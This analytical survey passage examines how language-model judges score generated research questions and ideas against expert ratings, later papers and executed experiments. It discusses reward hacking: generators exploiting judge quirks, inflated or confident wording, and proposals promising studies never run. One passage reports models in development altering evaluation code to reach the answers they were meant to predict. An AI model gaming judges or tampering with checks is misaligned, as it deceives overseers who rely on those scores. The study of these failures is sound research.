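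In training like Tong and colleagues', gap addressing would have little effect on the choice between narrow and broad questions, since the best question gets almost full marks under either prompt. The difference comes from originality and non-obviousness, where the original prompt leads by 0.49 and 0.35. A generator that wrote both kinds of question would therefore learn to write more narrow ones, and its scores would rise as it moved away from the kind of question the experts preferred.

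This prediction assumes that the judge marked the new questions down for being broad. But the revised prompt also dropped the requirements to be specific and answerable, so some of the questions may have become vague. A good judge should mark down vague questions, and the generator would then learn to be specific, which is much less worrying. Removing one instruction at a time would show which explanation is right.

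### How well the result holds up

*Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites RQ-Bench as evidence that model judges prefer generated questions that experts rate lower. This happened in the 50 cases, but the test's design may exaggerate the difference between model and expert judgments.

The generator had five chances to beat one authors' question. Suppose a judge has no preference at all and ranks the six questions at random, without ties. The probability that one of the generator's *n* questions comes first is

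$$P = \frac{n}{n+1} = \frac{5}{6} \approx 83\%$$

Gemini's 82 per cent is therefore no higher than a judge could reach by choosing at random. The experts compared only two questions at a time, so an expert choosing at random would pick the generated one half the time. The same arithmetic could explain much of the rise in side-by-side scoring, because when a judge stops giving ties and breaks them at random, most go to the side with five entries.

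The narrowness result is stronger because the five chances favoured the generator in that comparison, and it still did worse. In side-by-side scoring, both judges rated GPT-5.5's least source-bound question as broader than the authors' question only 1.9 per cent of the time.

Sinhahajari and colleagues do not say how they chose GPT-5.5's "best" question for the experts. For the similarity test, they used the question with the highest average novelty score from the judges. In one printed example, about a way to speed up text generation, the question the experts saw was also the judge's top-ranked one. If judge scores decided all 50 choices, the experts saw the winners of best-of-*n* selection with *n* = 5, which tend to be questions that the judge overrates.

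That would make the test less informative about how judges handle ordinary questions but more informative about judge gaming. If the researchers had also shown the experts a random question from each set of five as a control, they could have seen whether the judge's choice was better than, worse than or about as good as the random one.

The authors' questions also had an advantage, because a model wrote each one with access to the finished paper. The question in the text-generation example includes the method, "a controlled bias via a stepwise process reward model", although a research question is not supposed to commit to one. An expert may find such a question less obvious because it includes an insight that came only from doing the research. The papers were also recent and highly cited, so the experts may have recognized some of the questions.

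Gemini wrote the authors' questions and still preferred GPT-5.5's, so a bias toward its own wording can't explain its verdicts. Another rule in the rubric might explain some of them, because it requires a judge to give 0 on all three criteria to any question it considers off-topic. A question about language models could look off-topic beside a paper on chess and shogi, even though the authors' paper built on that work. Gemini's originality scores vary about twice as much for the authors' questions as for GPT-5.5's best ones, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

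The two experts also differed. Expert 1 preferred the authors' question in 39 pairs and GPT-5.5's in 7, which is far from chance. Expert 2 split 28 to 19, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

Sinhahajari and colleagues argue that narrowness explains the experts' preferences, because the question the model judges rated less source-bound was often the one an expert found less obvious. The two judgements matched in 72 to 76 per cent of pairs for Expert 1 but only 46 to 50 per cent for Expert 2. Even the higher figures are weak evidence, because always picking the authors' question would have matched Expert 1 in 78 per cent of pairs and Expert 2 in 56 per cent. The experts complained of narrowness in their comments, but the scores don't show that it decided their individual choices.

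### Evidence from ideas and hypotheses

Model judges may also disagree with experts because they give almost everything similar marks. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 6,749 scientists rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. Three model judges used the same rubric. Their ratings never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings, and most fell in the upper middle of the nine-point scale. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reports a similar bias toward medium novelty when models judge machine learning ideas.

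The RQ-Bench scores look much the same. Scoring questions alone, Gemini gave GPT-5.5's best questions an average of 1.98 for non-obviousness, with a standard deviation of only 0.25, so nearly all of them got a 2. When scores are this close together, small quirks in the judge's scoring can decide which question wins, even if the judge has no general bias toward gap-shaped questions.

Bao and colleagues also found that scientists rated hypotheses resembling their own as less novel, yet were more willing to adopt them. This may not hold for questions, since a hypothesis is a proposed answer, but it is a reason not to treat novelty as a measure of value. The experts in RQ-Bench judged only non-obviousness, and were not asked which question was more important or which they would rather work on.

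Models that generate research ideas seem to describe one kind of gap especially often. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine models the titles and abstracts of the earlier works behind 11,683 published papers. They separated each idea into a method and a motivation, which states the gap and is therefore close to a problem formulation. The models described the gap as a need to connect separate literatures, methods or evidence in 47 to 64 per cent of their ideas, compared with 12 per cent for the human papers. Extended reasoning made this framing more common in both of the models tested with it, and raised the share from 50 to 71 per cent in one of them.

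These ideas were not narrow in the way the RQ-Bench experts described. In a closer analysis of two models, Chen and colleagues found that human researchers more often made a local change, such as replacing one component of a method or separating two mechanisms, while the models tended to combine things. The two studies' results may differ because of their inputs. Chen and colleagues supplied four to eight papers and asked for gaps across them, whereas just over half of the RQ-Bench questions rest on a single earlier paper, so there are no other papers to connect it to. Both results are consistent with a generator that produces whatever form of gap its instructions suggest. However, Chen and colleagues did not test whether judges reward that form.

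There is also evidence that model judges don't generally prefer machine-written work. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) compared untested rewrites of 26 research ideas with the originals, which their authors had carried out. A model judge that saw only the text rated the original more novel in 19 pairs and the rewrite more novel in 3. Its overall verdict still favoured the rewrite in 10 pairs, and Li and Chen warn that optimizing against such a judge will select for bold claims that nobody can check.

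Their result may differ from RQ-Bench's partly because novelty judges are unstable, as Sternlicht and colleagues found, and partly because the material was different. Researchers had revised those ideas in response to experiments and reading, and a full description gives a judge evidence of that work. Research questions in RQ-Bench average about 25 words, which leaves a judge far less to assess besides the form.

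## The case for judging questions by what later comes of them

Model judges and experts both score a proposal before anyone has tried it. On the third view of judge scores, their verdicts are therefore guesses, which can agree and still be wrong. *IdeaScientist* (2026), for example, compares model judges with two experts on 50 generated research proposals. The three best judges' scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59, about as closely as the two experts' scores correlated with each other (0.56). These judges are fair substitutes for an expert, but only later results can show whether the expert was right.

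Experts may not be good at this kind of prediction. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in language processing which of two competing methods from published papers had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five specialists judged each of the 45 pairs, and their majority verdict was right for 48.9 per cent of the pairs, no better than chance. Supporters of the third view therefore want to check scores against experiments or against the research that other people later publish.

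### Forty-three ideas carried out

In the largest test of this kind, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the 2024 study in which experts had rated AI proposals above human ones. Each researcher received a random idea from their preferred topics, without learning its source. Nineteen of the ideas came from human experts and 24 from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

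The researchers had three months and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details of the experiments, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. They handed in their code and a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas had come from, wrote 181 reviews. They scored the work on scales from 1 to 10 that closely followed those of the first study.

| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
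|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four criteria. The AI ideas started with a significant lead on each criterion and finished behind on each. Whether the final human lead is significant depends on how the reviews are counted. If every review is a separate observation, human ideas scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, overall quality and soundness (which only the second group of reviewers rated), but not on novelty. If the reviews of each idea are first averaged, none of the differences is significant. Averaging is safer, because the four or five reviews of a project all depend on how that one project happened to turn out. The study shows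 that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that they ended up worse. Later papers sometimes miss this distinction. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026), for instance, cites the study as finding that AI ideas score significantly lower after execution.

A developer who keeps the top-scoring ideas cares more about whether the ideas with high first scores later did well. Si and colleagues found little sign that they did. The correlation between first and final scores ran from −0.32 for excitement to 0.17 for effectiveness among the AI ideas, and from −0.08 for novelty to 0.21 for excitement among the human ideas. With only 24 ideas, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance, so the negative figure for excitement may be noise, and the study can't rule out that the first scores had modest predictive value.

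Unlike the human ideas, the AI ideas were also selected from a much larger pool before any expert rated them. If that selection favoured proposals that look good on paper, and the experts partly shared that preference, judge gaming would produce a steep fall in scores after execution. Testing this would require also carrying out a random sample of the rejected AI proposals to see whether their scores fall less.

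### A weak method or a weak question

The fall in scores reflects the methods more than the research questions. The first reviewers had often assumed that a method would work, and one wrote that a proposal's value was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". The second group saw the results and rated the methods' effectiveness at 4.13 on average, between 3 (mostly on a par with existing methods) and 5 (mixed results), which indicates little improvement.

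All 43 ideas were ways of prompting a language model, on topics such as social bias, factual accuracy and safety. A reviewer said that one AI-generated idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", did no better than a basic prompt for empathy. That is a good reason to drop the method, but people may still want to know how to make a model respond with more empathy.

A single attempt is also a poor test of a question. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the reasonable methods would answer a question well. The probability that at least one of *k* independently chosen methods succeeds is

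$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If *p* is one in five, a single attempt fails 80 per cent of the time even though the question is answerable. At least one of five attempts would succeed 67 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten would succeed 89 per cent of the time. Si and colleagues had one researcher try each idea once, but separating bad questions from bad methods would require trying several methods on each question.

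The novelty scores are better evidence of an inflated first impression, because an idea doesn't become less new when it fails. Novelty fell by 1.05 points for the AI ideas and hardly changed for the human ones. Reviewers may have seen more clearly how little was new once a researcher had turned the proposal into a working system. They may also have marked disappointing projects down on everything, since changes in novelty correlated strongly with changes in the overall score (0.81). They correlated less with changes in effectiveness (0.43), so poor results probably don't explain the whole drop.

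In some cases, the first reviewers had given credit for a study that was never carried out. An AI proposal called "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" included a study in which native speakers and cultural experts would rate the model's output, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used a model judge instead to save money and time, and a later reviewer complained about the lack of human evaluation. The same substitution happened with six of the 24 AI ideas and none of the human ones. A generator doesn't have to run the studies it proposes, so promising human evaluation is an easy way to raise any proposal's score. But when Si and colleagues left out those six ideas, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores, by nearly the same margins.

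Some questions are worth asking whichever way the experiment turns out. One of the human ideas was to test whether prompting alone, without retraining, could make a model behave as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge. A clear "no" would also have been useful, because developers would have learned that they need more resource-intensive methods. An effectiveness score does not reward such an answer, so a judge trained on effectiveness would undervalue such questions.

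### Matching ideas with later papers

At the study's rates of pay, executing and reviewing the 43 projects cost about $123,000, excluding computing. *HINDSIGHT* (Jiang, 2026) avoids this cost by using existing research. It gives a generator only the literature from before a certain date, then looks for the generator's ideas in later papers.

Jiang set the date at June 2023 and collected 27,589 papers on ten AI topics from the following 30 months. The generator, Llama 3.3, wrote 200 ideas, each with a problem statement and a method. For half of them, it started from an earlier paper and could retrieve others, while for the rest it received only a topic name.

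A computer then turned every idea and every later paper into an embedding and found the 20 papers closest to each idea. A paper counted as a match if its similarity to the idea was at least 0.96, where 1 means identical. Each paper *p* has an impact score

$$h(p) = 0.6\,\hat{c}(p) + 0.4\,v(p)$$

where *ĉ*(*p*) is its citation count, rescaled so that the least-cited paper in the collection gets 0 and the most-cited gets 1, and *v*(*p*) is 1 if the paper appeared at one of seven leading conferences and 0 otherwise. An idea receives the highest score among its matches, or zero if it has none. Separately, a model judge, Qwen3-32B, rated each idea three times from 1 to 10, and Jiang averaged the ratings.

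| Measure | Ideas with retrieval | Ideas without retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| HindSight score | 0.297 | 0.119 |
| Share of ideas with a match | 81% | 42% |
| Judge's overall score | 7.44 | 7.40 |
| Judge's novelty score | 6.68 | 7.11 |
| Judge's expected-impact score | 7.87 | 8.17 |
| Judge's feasibility score | 7.68 | 7.09 |

The judge's ratings of overall quality were practically the same, while the HindSight scores differed by a factor of 2.5. Among the ideas with retrieval, HindSight scores also correlated negatively with judged novelty (−0.29) and judged impact (−0.23). Jiang concludes that model judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel, and warns that optimizing for their scores could produce impressive but empty proposals. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) cites the finding as a reason to distrust judge ratings.

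### What the HindSight score measures

Most of the 2.5-fold gap in average score comes from how often ideas matched anything. Dividing each average by the share of ideas with a match gives the average among matched ideas, which is 0.37 with retrieval and 0.28 without, a factor of 1.3. The difference in match rates accounts for the remaining factor of 1.9.

Citations contribute little to the scores. The median idea with retrieval scored 0.403. A paper that did not appear at a leading conference can reach that score only if it has about two thirds as many citations as the most-cited paper in the collection, and few papers do. So the median idea almost certainly got 0.4 because a similar paper had appeared at a leading conference, and 0.003 from citations.

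This favours crowded topics, because only the best match counts. Ideas with retrieval averaged 9.0 matches, against 3.3 for the others. If one in five matching papers had appeared at a leading conference, an idea with one match would have a 20 per cent chance of earning the 0.4 points, while an idea with nine would have an 87 per cent chance. A generator can get that many matches by proposing what many groups are already working on.

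Vague ideas are at a disadvantage for a different reason. A paper's abstract is full of technical detail, so a broad proposal will rarely reach the similarity threshold of 0.96, which is strict because nearly all texts about AI score between 0.91 and 0.98. The judge gave 8 out of 10 to a game-theoretic framework for aligning groups of AI systems, but it matched no paper. That may be because the idea is empty, as Jiang argues, or because a short, general description doesn't resemble an abstract. Problem formulations, which leave out the method, would face the same difficulty even if they were excellent.

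The size of the gap also depends on the threshold. At 0.93, nearly every idea has a match and the ideas with retrieval lead by a factor of only 1.1, but at 0.965 the factor is 3.8. Jiang chose 0.96 partly because it separated the two groups well, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the figure of 2.5.

The correlation with novelty is weak evidence of a fault in the judge. A correlation of −0.29 accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in rank, and we would expect some negative correlation even if the judge is right. An idea that is truly far from existing work will usually be far from the next 30 months of work too, because most papers extend earlier ones. The correlation was significant only among the ideas with retrieval. It was −0.14 among the others, where more than half the ideas tied at zero, and the difference between the two correlations could easily be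 due to chance. Jiang used only one judge model, so another might have given different results.

A more basic flaw is that Llama 3.3's training data runs to December 2023, six months past the literature cutoff. Jiang describes those six months as a safety margin against leaks, but the training data would have to end before the cutoff to provide one. The model may have been trained on a fifth of the "future" it was supposed to predict, including the papers that had the longest time to collect citations. The best example of a successful idea matched IP-Adapter, an image-generation paper from August 2023 with 1,397 citations. The same model wrote both sets of ideas, so a leak doesn't explain the gap unless retrieval helped the model recall its training data. The possible leak still undermines the claim that any of the ideas were forecasts.

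### Other ways of using later papers

A different matching rule can reverse the effect of vagueness. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, had models read a topic's recent papers and propose five ideas, then checked these against papers from the next three to four months. They repeated this 624 times across 52 machine learning topics. They used a model to judge whether a later paper shared an idea's problem and method, rather than relying on similarity alone. The most specific forecasts matched a later paper 20.5 per cent of the time, and the broadest 40.6 per cent.

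With the best strategy, a small Qwen2.5 model placed at least one matching idea in 95 per cent of its sets, compared with 76 per cent for GPT-4.1, a stronger model whose forecasts were more specific. Li and colleagues can't tell how much of the difference comes from breadth. They also found that people's agreement on what counts as a match was close to chance (a kappa of 0.135). So a generator trained on later publications could still exploit the judge that decides what matches. Jiang's rule would reward it for imitating the detail of an abstract, while Li and colleagues' rule might reward it for staying general.

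In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have already used later papers to train proposal generators. A model scored how closely each proposal resembled the nearest paper from the following year. Training raised one generator's score from 63.0 to 69.7, and in blind comparisons expert graduate students preferred the trained generator's proposals more often than the untrained one's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the measure favours mainstream work and can penalize an original proposal that nobody took up.

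One of their tests does bear on research questions. The untrained generator scored 63.0 when given both a research question and the background papers, 62.6 with the question alone, and 51.3 with the papers alone. Once the generator had the question, the papers did almost nothing more to point its proposal toward later research. But the researchers had taken each question from a later paper, so it already contained information about where the field went. The result shows that knowing the right question is valuable, not that the generator can find one.

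### Running and predicting experiments at scale

Computers can now carry out many machine learning ideas without human help. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns written ideas into code, runs hundreds of experiments in parallel and returns the results. Its two tasks were to train a small language model faster and to improve another model's training in mathematics.

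When the generator used earlier results to write new ideas, it found improvements within ten rounds. Training time on the first task fell from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, though the best human entry in a public competition took only 2.1. On the second task, accuracy rose from 48.0 to 69.4 per cent, slightly above the 68.8 per cent achieved by the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same problem.

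Reinforcement learning on the same results went less well. The average reward rose on both tasks, but the best idea in each round did not clearly improve. Ideas that failed to run received no reward, and complicated ideas failed more often, so the generator learned to propose simple ones. On the first task, versions of two minor changes to the training recipe made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the opening round and 119 by round 68.

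The higher average reflected real experiments, and no judge had to be persuaded. But the reward measured how reliably an idea ran as well as how good it was, and the generator improved reliability, which was easier. Si and colleagues also had to lock the evaluation code, because models had several times during development altered the program to give it access to the text it was supposed to predict.

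In both tasks, people had chosen the problem and the metric beforehand. This is a serious obstacle to using execution as a reward for problem formulations, because a formulation defines what counts as progress. A generator that wrote its own formulations and earned a reward whenever the experiments succeeded could learn to ask easy questions, so someone would still have to judge whether the success was worthwhile.

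When testing every idea is too expensive, a model can try to predict the results. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of methods with known outcomes and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It picked the better method in 77 per cent of test pairs, and in 64.4 per cent of the 45 pairs on which the specialists had done no better than chance. They also tested it on 33 pairs of unpublished ideas that researchers in Si, Hashimoto and Yang's study had carried out. It was right on 21, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports 77.1 per cent accuracy on similar pairs with a much smaller model, against 61.1 per cent for GPT-5 without special training.

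Current models have some of this ability without extra training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had five of them predict the effect of changes to working machine learning programs, and analysed 269 changes. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82 per cent of the time, and its predictions had an *R*² of 0.49, meaning that they shared about half their variation with the real results. Under a simple statistical model, the expected gain from picking the top-ranked idea, as a fraction of the gain from the truly best one, is

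$$\sqrt{R^2} = \sqrt{0.49} = 0.7$$

with both gains measured from the average idea. That is good enough to decide which experiments to run first. The task was somewhat easier than choosing among sincere proposals, though, because Bansal and colleagues had asked for half of the changes to make the program worse.

They also had two models carry out each other's ideas, and 58 of 66 ideas gave nearly the same result whichever model wrote the code. This suggests that executing a precisely described method is a fair test of it. Some of the exceptions left important choices open, so the two models in effect ran different experiments. The same could happen with a problem formulation, which leaves the whole method open.

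A predictor trained on experimental results is still a judge, and a generator could learn to exploit its errors. The predictor at least learns from experiments instead of opinions, but it learns only which method works better for a goal that someone else has set.

Rewarding true results can also encourage obvious claims. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* addresses this by having a panel of other models rate every possible claim in advance. A generator scores above zero only if its claims hold more often than the panel predicted, so it gains nothing from stating claims the panel already expects to be true. Something similar would be useful for research questions, but the scoring requires a complete list of claims whose truth is known, and open questions have no such list.

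### Questions without an outcome

A question that nobody pursues gets either no score or a score of zero, depending on the method, and neither is evidence about its value. The questions with outcomes are an unrepresentative sample, because researchers and funders mostly choose those they expect to succeed. The outcomes can't fully correct their opinions, because they used those opinions to choose which questions to pursue.

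Random assignment would avoid this problem, and Si, Hashimoto and Yang showed that it can be done for methods. Doing it for questions would take much more work. Trying five methods on each of 43 questions, at 103 hours per trial, would take about 22,000 hours, or eleven years of full-time work.

Citations are also evidence about a whole paper. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) makes this point about a benchmark that, like HindSight, scores ideas through published work. Citations may depend a good deal on the paper's timing. *FAME* (2026) predicts a paper's impact from how well it fits where its field is already heading, and on 3,200 papers this worked significantly better than asking language models. Citations may therefore partly reflect how many other researchers were working in the same direction.

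It can also take far longer to see a question's value than any of these studies allow. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and biologists took little notice until 1900. His question would have scored zero with a 30-month window. A ten-year window would catch more questions whose value emerges slowly, but by then developers would have replaced the generator they wanted to train.

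## Whether wording and fashionable topics change the score

Researchers can test whether wording affects a judge's scores without waiting years for an outcome. They write the same proposal in two ways and have the judge score both versions, which should get the same score. If one style consistently scores higher, a generator could learn to write in it.

Wording is easier to test than topic because a writer can add confident phrases to a question without changing what it asks. Moving the question from soil chemistry to language models makes it a different question, which may be worth more or less.

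### Padding and hedging

Verbosity bias occurs when an answer's length changes its score even though the extra words add nothing. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested for it by padding the worse of two answers to maths and science questions and checking whether the judge changed its verdict. Six models available in 2024 changed their verdicts in 2 to 12 per cent of cases.

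Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, repeated the test with newer judges and also padded the better answer. Five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, changed at most 4 per cent of their verdicts when the worse answer was padded, but 13 to 20 per cent when the better one was. Asking again changed at most 3 per cent. These judges therefore penalise padding, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore length. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to reward padding, and changed 19 per cent of its verdicts when the worse answer was padded.

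A judge that penalizes padding is not always biased, because the two answers in each pair differed mainly in clarity, and padding can make a clear answer less clear. *Judging the Judges* (2026) ran a test without that difference, comparing 50 answers with longer versions that added elaboration but no new facts. Three judges preferred the longer versions, by 0.24 to 0.44 on a measure where zero means no preference. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that length had almost no effect on any of 21 judges on a set of general conversation questions. Whether a generator gains by writing more therefore depends on the judge and on how the extra words change the text.

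Confidence bias is a judge's tendency to favor writing that sounds sure. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), a general test of model judges, more assertive phrasing in one answer raised the probability of a verdict for that answer by 0.04 to 0.11.

In a larger experiment, *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 submissions to a machine learning conference, once in confident language and once in hedged language, with instructions not to change the claims or evidence. Six model judges then reviewed each version separately and rated it from 1 to 10. For every judge, the confident version outscored the hedged one more often than the hedged version outscored the confident one, by a factor of 1.3 to 7.0.

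Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the strongest preference for confident wording. It scored the confident version higher for 40 per cent of the papers, the hedged version higher for 6 per cent, and the two equally for the rest. At the study's acceptance threshold, it would have accepted 21.0 per cent of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8 per cent only in their hedged version. Yet its scores for the original papers agreed with human reviewers' scores slightly better than the humans agreed with each other (0.882 against 0.835), so a judge can agree well with experts on ordinary papers and still be easy to sway with wording.

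Most of the difference was a penalty for hedging. All six judges scored the hedged versions significantly below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly above them. However, the hedged rewrites changed the wording more. They raised the number of hedges, such as "may" or "appears", from 1.5 to 13.6 per thousand words, while the confident rewrites raised the number of emphatic words only from 1.9 to 3.2, so bolder ones might have gained more. Heavy hedging can also weaken the claim itself. On an automatic check of factual consistency with the originals, the hedged versions scored 0.895 and the confident ones 0.965.

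A problem formulation reports no results, so its confident or cautious wording applies to other claims, such as that the problem is unsolved or that the answer would matter. A careful author often has to hedge these claims. Gharat and Komiyama's rubric gives credit for acknowledging caveats and missing definitions, but a judge without such a rule might deduct points for the same admissions. Nobody has tested this by repeating the experiment on formulations.

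### One idea in fifteen versions

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether wording changes the scores of research ideas. Its benchmark, SciStyleBench, contains 600 ideas from papers at two machine learning conferences. DeepSeek-V3 wrote 14 variants of each idea, making 15 versions with the original text.

| Group | Versions |
|---|---|
| Reference | The original, a paraphrase, and a plain version without rhetoric |
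| Style only | Verbose; grand and visionary; overconfident; full of novelty claims; focused on applications |
| Changed substance | Hollow, with the support removed and the persuasive tone kept; flawed, with a weakness in the logic; enriched, with added substance |
| Mixed | Hollow with grand language and novelty claims; flawed with confidence; enriched and verbose; "Ultimate Hype", which combines grand language, novelty claims and applications |

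The example in the next table is illustrative and does not come from the benchmark. It shows a rewrite of the idea of using a robust estimator in a bandit problem with heavy-tailed payoffs.

| Version | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
| Plain | Replace the average in the standard bandit algorithm with a robust estimator, and test whether regret still grows logarithmically when payoffs have finite variance but no fixed bounds. |
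| Inflated | Intelligent decision-making stands on the brink of a new era. Our unprecedented approach, with the power to transform fields from finance to medicine, replaces the average in the standard bandit algorithm with a robust estimator, and tests whether regret still grows logarithmically when payoffs have finite variance but no fixed bounds. |
| Inflated and hollow | Intelligent decision-making stands on the brink of a new era. Our unprecedented approach tames extreme payoffs once and for all, with the power to transform fields from finance to medicine. |

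The first two versions propose the same work, and the third proposes almost nothing. A good judge would give the first two about the same score and the third a much lower one.

Each judge scored every version for novelty, feasibility, significance, rigour and clarity in three settings. The first setting provided only the idea. The second added titles and abstracts from a fixed pool of papers in the same field, and the third instead added those of the 50 papers most relevant to the idea. All versions of an idea came with the same papers, so differences in the literature can't explain differences between their scores. With 600 ideas and 15 versions of each, every setting has 9,000 texts to score.

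### What the three measures capture

The Style Bias Index (SBI) is meant to show how much the score moves when only the style changes. For a version *p* of idea *i*, scored on criterion *d*, Ji and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{SBI}(p)=\mathbb{E}_{i,d}\Big[\big|\,(J_{p}-J_{\text{plain}})-(J_{\text{para}}-J_{\text{plain}})\,\big|\Big]$$

where *J* is the judge's score, "para" is the paraphrase and 𝔼 is the average over ideas and criteria. The score of the plain version appears twice with opposite signs and cancels, which leaves

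$$\mathrm{SBI}(p)=\mathbb{E}_{i,d}\big[\,|J_{p}-J_{\text{para}}|\,\big]$$

The index is therefore the average size of the score difference from a paraphrase, ignoring direction. A judge that adds half a point to every inflated idea has an index of 0.5, and so does a judge that adds half a point to half of them and subtracts half a point from the rest. Only the first judge gives a generator a general reason to inflate its writing. Averaging the signed differences would distinguish the two judges.

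Random variation also raises the index. If a judge's scores for the same text vary with a standard deviation of *σ*, and the variation follows a bell curve, two scores will differ on average by

$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\approx 1.13\,\sigma$$

Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each of six judges review the same papers ten times, and for four of the judges the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. A judge whose scores vary that much would have an index of about 0.56 even if it didn't react to style, and the average index in SciStyleBench is 0.566. The comparison is rough because the judges differ, the scoring scales may differ too, and a judge set to give the same answer every time would have no such noise. But the index still needs a baseline, such as the difference in scores between two neutral paraphrases.

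The other two measures use pairs in which one version has more substance:

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(a,b)\in Q}\mathbf{1}\big[J(a)>J(b)\big]$$

Here *Q* is the set of pairs, *a* is the version with more substance, and the bracket is 1 if the judge scores *a* higher and 0 otherwise. For the Substance Recognition Rate (SRR), the pairs are enriched against plain, plain against hollow, and plain against flawed. For the Adversarial Win Rate (AWR), each pair contains a substantial idea in plain wording and a weak one in persuasive wording. The two rates overlap somewhat because the hollow version in the SRR pairs also keeps its persuasive tone.

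A tie counts as a failure in both rates. If a judge ties a fraction *t* of the pairs and is right in a fraction *c* of the rest, its rate is

$$(1-t)\,c$$

A low rate may therefore mean that the judge fell for the packaging, or only that it gave both versions the same score.

### Results by judge

Ji and colleagues tested four general-purpose models and two that specialise in reviewing research. The figures below are for judges given no help in recognising style.

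| Judge | SBI, no literature (lower is better) | SRR, no literature | AWR, no literature | AWR, 50 relevant papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.780 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.354 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.308 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.487 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| OpenReviewer | 0.494 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| AI-Scientist-Llama3.1-8B | 0.478 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.22 |

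Averaged over the three settings, the four general-purpose judges had an SBI of 0.566, an SRR of 0.504 and an AWR of 0.554. These averages may not describe any single judge, though they suggest that model judges are little better than a coin toss when style and substance conflict. Without added literature, the AWR ranges from 0.01 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.94 for Qwen3.5-4B, the smallest model in the test. Leaving out Llama-3.1-8B raises the average AWR over the three settings from 0.55 to 0.70.

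A judge that guessed at random and never gave ties would score about one half, so the Llama result is not guesswork. Ties alone probably don't explain it either, because Llama's scores for the style-only versions differed from those for the paraphrase by 1.35 points on average. Llama may have scored the style-only versions higher because of their style. OpenReviewer shows the opposite pattern when it receives the fixed pool of papers. Its SBI drops to 0.078 and both its rates drop to zero. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the model giving nearly every text the same score.

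Ties may also partly explain why DeepSeek-V3.2 seems to do worse with relevant papers. Its AWR fell from 0.75 to 0.42, but its SBI also fell, from 0.487 to 0.202, so its scores moved closer together. If it still picked the right version in 75 per cent of the pairs it did not tie, ties in 44 per cent of all pairs would account for the whole fall in AWR. Reporting wins, losses and ties separately would show how much of the fall came from ties.

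The rates are also less precise than their printed standard errors suggest. The printed values match *r*(1 − *r*)/100, which is the variance of a rate *r* measured on 100 comparisons, and the standard error is the square root of that. For a rate near one half, the standard error is 0.05, not the printed 0.0025, so a gap of less than about 0.14 between two such judges could be chance. The gap between 0.01 and 0.94 is far too large to be chance.

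Clarity and feasibility scores changed most with style, with indices of 1.185 and 0.702. Clarity is supposed to depend on wording, so a judge that marks a verbose version as less clear may be right. If those two figures cover the same judges and settings as the overall average of 0.566, the other three criteria (novelty, significance and rigour) averaged only about 0.31. This lower average is more relevant to judging research questions, where novelty and importance matter most.

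### Changes at the top of the list

A small change in score matters most when it changes which ideas a developer keeps. Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas in each style and compared each ranking with that of the plain versions. On average, 4.6 per cent of the top 5 changed, or roughly one idea in every four lists, and 15.9 per cent of the top 30 changed, or about five ideas per list.

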